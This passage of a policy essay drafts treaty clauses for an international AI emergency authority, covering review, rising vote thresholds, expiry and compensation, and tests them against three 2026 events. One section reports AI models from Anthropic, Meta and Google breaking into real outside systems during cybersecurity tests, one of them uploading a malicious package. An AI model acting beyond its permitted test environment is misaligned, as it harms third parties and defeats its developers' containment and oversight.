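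> **5. Reasons.** Within 24 hours of each decision, the authority publishes a description of the danger, the evidence, every order, each member's vote with any dissent, and the date the orders lapse. It may withhold only details that would help someone cause harm or would expose an informant. It gives any details it withholds to the review panel at once.

Existing courts are poorly suited to the review. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states and usually takes several years to decide them. National courts are quicker, but they would reach conflicting decisions and might never see another country's intelligence. An ombudsperson like the one for the UN terrorism blacklist can see some secret material but cannot annul anything. A standing panel of judges, advised by technical experts, would need security clearance before any crisis began. Members without a seat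 on the council should choose the judges, since those countries are the most likely to receive orders they had no part in making.

> **6. Review.** The panel rules on the declaration and on every order within 72 hours, before the full council votes. Any affected person, company or state may complain later, and the panel decides each complaint within seven days. It may annul or narrow an order. An order lapses if the panel does not review it in time.

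The last sentence makes delay count against the authority, which would otherwise gain by sending its evidence late. A company could exploit the same rule by sending the panel more documents than it can read in time, so the judges should be able to rule on the evidence they have and assume that anything a party withholds would hurt that party's case.

When a company or state cannot see the secret evidence, a security-cleared lawyer should argue on its behalf. Otherwise the panel would hear only the authority's account of that evidence. This is a partial remedy, because the lawyer could not discuss the evidence with the client, who may be the only one able to spot a technical mistake.

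### Expiry and the votes to continue

Under the model clause, an emergency ends unless the council of 15 governments votes to continue it. The majority needed rises over time, a rule adapted from Ackerman's proposal.

| Illustrative period | Votes needed | Members who can stop the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 3 | 2 of the 3 members on call | 2 of the 3 |
| Days 4 to 33 | 9 of 15 | 7 |
| Days 34 to 63 | 11 of 15 | 5 |
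| Each 30 days after that | 13 of 15 | 3 |

At least seven of the 15 members must withhold their votes to stop the measures, since that leaves only eight votes, one short of the nine needed. An abstention or absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against.

These rules protect a minority better as time passes, when the authority has had longer to solve the problem and its officials have grown more used to their powers. The draft treaty instead protects its two council members by letting either of them veto a pause on a training run. If neither does, the pause lasts until the technical body considers the run safe. A third country whose company had to stop would have no vote on the pause and no fixed date for its end.

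A drawback of the rising majorities is that three members could end a halt that the world still needed. For example, suppose a company has lost control of a system and the other 12 members want to keep it offline after day 63. The halt would still end if the company's home government voted against extending it, perhaps to protect an important industry, and persuaded an ally and a country that depends on its loans to do the same.

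Taking away the home government's vote would make the problem worse unless the number of votes required also fell. If continuing the halt still took 13 votes and only 14 members could vote, two members could end it. The requirement would have to fall to 12, so that ending the halt again took three members, none of them the home government. A member could then try to take away a rival's vote by accusing it of responsibility, so the review panel would have to rule on the accusation first.

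A better solution is to make the majority depend on how much the order covers. Keeping one dangerous system offline does little to concentrate power. A general halt to training does much more, because it preserves the lead of whoever is ahead. The highest majority can apply to general halts alone:

> **7. Expiry.** All orders lapse after 72 hours unless nine members vote to continue them for 30 days. A second 30 days requires 11 votes, and each later period requires 13. If an order covers only one named system and the review panel confirms that the danger continues, 11 votes are enough for each later period. The council may not declare a new emergency over the same danger with fewer votes than an extension would require.

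In the example, the 12 members could then keep the system offline unless five objected. The final sentence blocks the method Hungary's government used when it replaced one emergency with another, although a determined majority could still describe an old danger as a new one.

### Compensation and inquiry

If the authority never had to pay compensation for its mistakes, officials would have little reason to keep an order narrow. If it had to compensate every loss, they might hesitate in a real emergency, and a reckless company could collect compensation even though it had created the danger. Making the countries that voted for an order pay would discourage orders based on pretexts, but it would also give poorer members a strong reason to vote no. A common fund, financed by all members and the largest developers, avoids that problem.

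> **8. Compensation and inquiry.** The fund compensates anyone who loses money through an unlawful order, and anyone who loses money by obeying a lawful order and did not cause the danger. An independent inquiry begins when the emergency ends or after six months, whichever comes first. It examines delays as well as unnecessary measures, and publishes withheld evidence as soon as that is safe.

Chatham House recommends an audit after a crisis and suggests that a stronger network of AI safety institutes or the UN's scientific panel on AI could host it. The institutes would be a poor choice here because they would be judging their own technical findings. The UN panel would be more independent, provided that no one conducting the audit had advised on the emergency declaration.

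Inquiries can also reach a different conclusion from judges. Canadian law required an inquiry after the 2022 emergency. The inquiry found in 2023 that the government had met the legal standard, but a federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had not. An inquiry can establish what officials knew and recommend changes, but it shouldn't replace a court that can annul an order while it is in force.

### Three events of 2026

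Three events show how the trigger would work in practice. On the public evidence, none would justify a declaration.

| Test | Intrusions during AI tests | November outages | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grave harm, present or imminent** | Real intrusions, but no mass harm | Wide but temporary disruption | Possible, but not immediate |
| **AI as the cause** | Yes | Indirect at most | Yes, AI models helped to find them |
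| **Ordinary means inadequate** | No, developers could stop the tests | No, operators could make repairs | Not shown |
| **Independent evidence** | Three developers' admissions | None of a common cause | Two companies' separate findings, details secret |

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

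Meta and Google confirmed that their own models had hacked other companies, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These incidents should oblige an authority to meet, because three leading developers had failed to contain their models. They would fall short of the standard for declaring an emergency, since the developers could end the danger by stopping the tests or disconnecting them from the internet.

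In the first hours, the authority could have acted on a false alarm. The owner of a hacked system would have seen a skilled intruder without knowing that a test was responsible, and the members on call might have suspended the model for three days. That mistake would have been understandable and done little harm.

A rival government could use the failures as a pretext, arguing that American companies had lost control of AI in general and proposing a halt to all their training. The rule requiring the least restrictive order should block that proposal, because the failures occurred in only one kind of test.

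The evidence could also be biased the other way, because much of it came from the developers, who had reason to blame a configuration error. A duty to report such incidents and give outside investigators access should therefore apply at all times, even when no emergency has been declared.

In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency. The aviation outage grounded aircraft for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US government said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were connected or that criminals or other hostile actors had caused them.

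AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations were rushing to repair security flaws that AI tools had found, and hurried repairs can cause new failures. If so, the appropriate response is to test repairs better rather than to halt AI training, which would not have restored email service.

This is nevertheless the event most likely to set off a badly written trigger. A rule that activated emergency powers whenever several essential services failed within a week would probably have applied, even though nobody had found a common cause. The public was also alarmed, and *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) describes panic-buying. An authority under that kind of pressure might declare an emergency to be seen to act.

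Grantham-Philips and colleagues mention that hackers breached an unclassified Central Intelligence Agency system the same month as the outages. A government looking for a pretext could also have presented the breach and the outages as one campaign and claimed that the proof was secret. The review panel would have to ask for evidence connecting each failure to the same AI system, and the companies' repair records could contradict the government's claim.

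The cryptographic weaknesses are the closest of the three cases. Cryptography protects bank passwords, private calls and electricity grids (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

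The separate discoveries are good evidence that the weaknesses exist. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery new and valid, but had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The agency's assessment is therefore a second opinion from someone who was not an independent source. A cleared reviewer can check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever supplied it, which is an advantage over most intelligence.

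The case does not meet the imminence requirement. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the two companies saw no immediate threat to the public and that three US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography. Ordinary means were also available, since organisations can switch to newer standards without the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, though US government agencies have until 2035.

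Secret evidence could change the answer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. A short order suspending the relevant functions of certain models might be justified if reviewers saw proof that a criminal group had stolen the method and was close to using it.

Without waiting for an emergency, the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI research on cryptography, and all three did so, according to two unnamed sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), though VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had complied. The agency was also considering security clearances for researchers, limits on what customers can do with commercial models, and a right to see significant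 code-breaking findings first.

There are good arguments for a pause. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government was right to make such decisions. But the agency's work includes breaking codes, so a right to see new methods first would give it an advantage from research that others had stopped. No public evidence shows that this was its motive. The model clause would make its motive matter less, because it forbids whoever orders a pause from exploiting the results.

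The pause could also weaken defence. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead. One of the unnamed sources estimated Anthropic's delay at nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The other warned that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

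Vague official warnings also caused confusion. On 2 December the agencies announced the danger without identifying it. Anthropic had published unrelated research on a newer kind of cryptography two days earlier, and it was unclear whether the warning referred to that research. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had to explain that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The British agency removed some of the confusion the next day by stating, without naming an algorithm, that the two matters were separate. An authority could include this kind of clarification in its first notice.

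Anthropic's pause began in October. The request for it stayed secret for weeks and had no published end date. If the pause had been an order under the model clause, the authority would have published it within a day, and by early December it would have been close to needing 13 of 15 votes to continue. But the clause would not have applied, because a national agency was dealing with companies in its own country. To cover such cases, governments would have to accept the same duties to publish, review and end a pause when they request one themselves.
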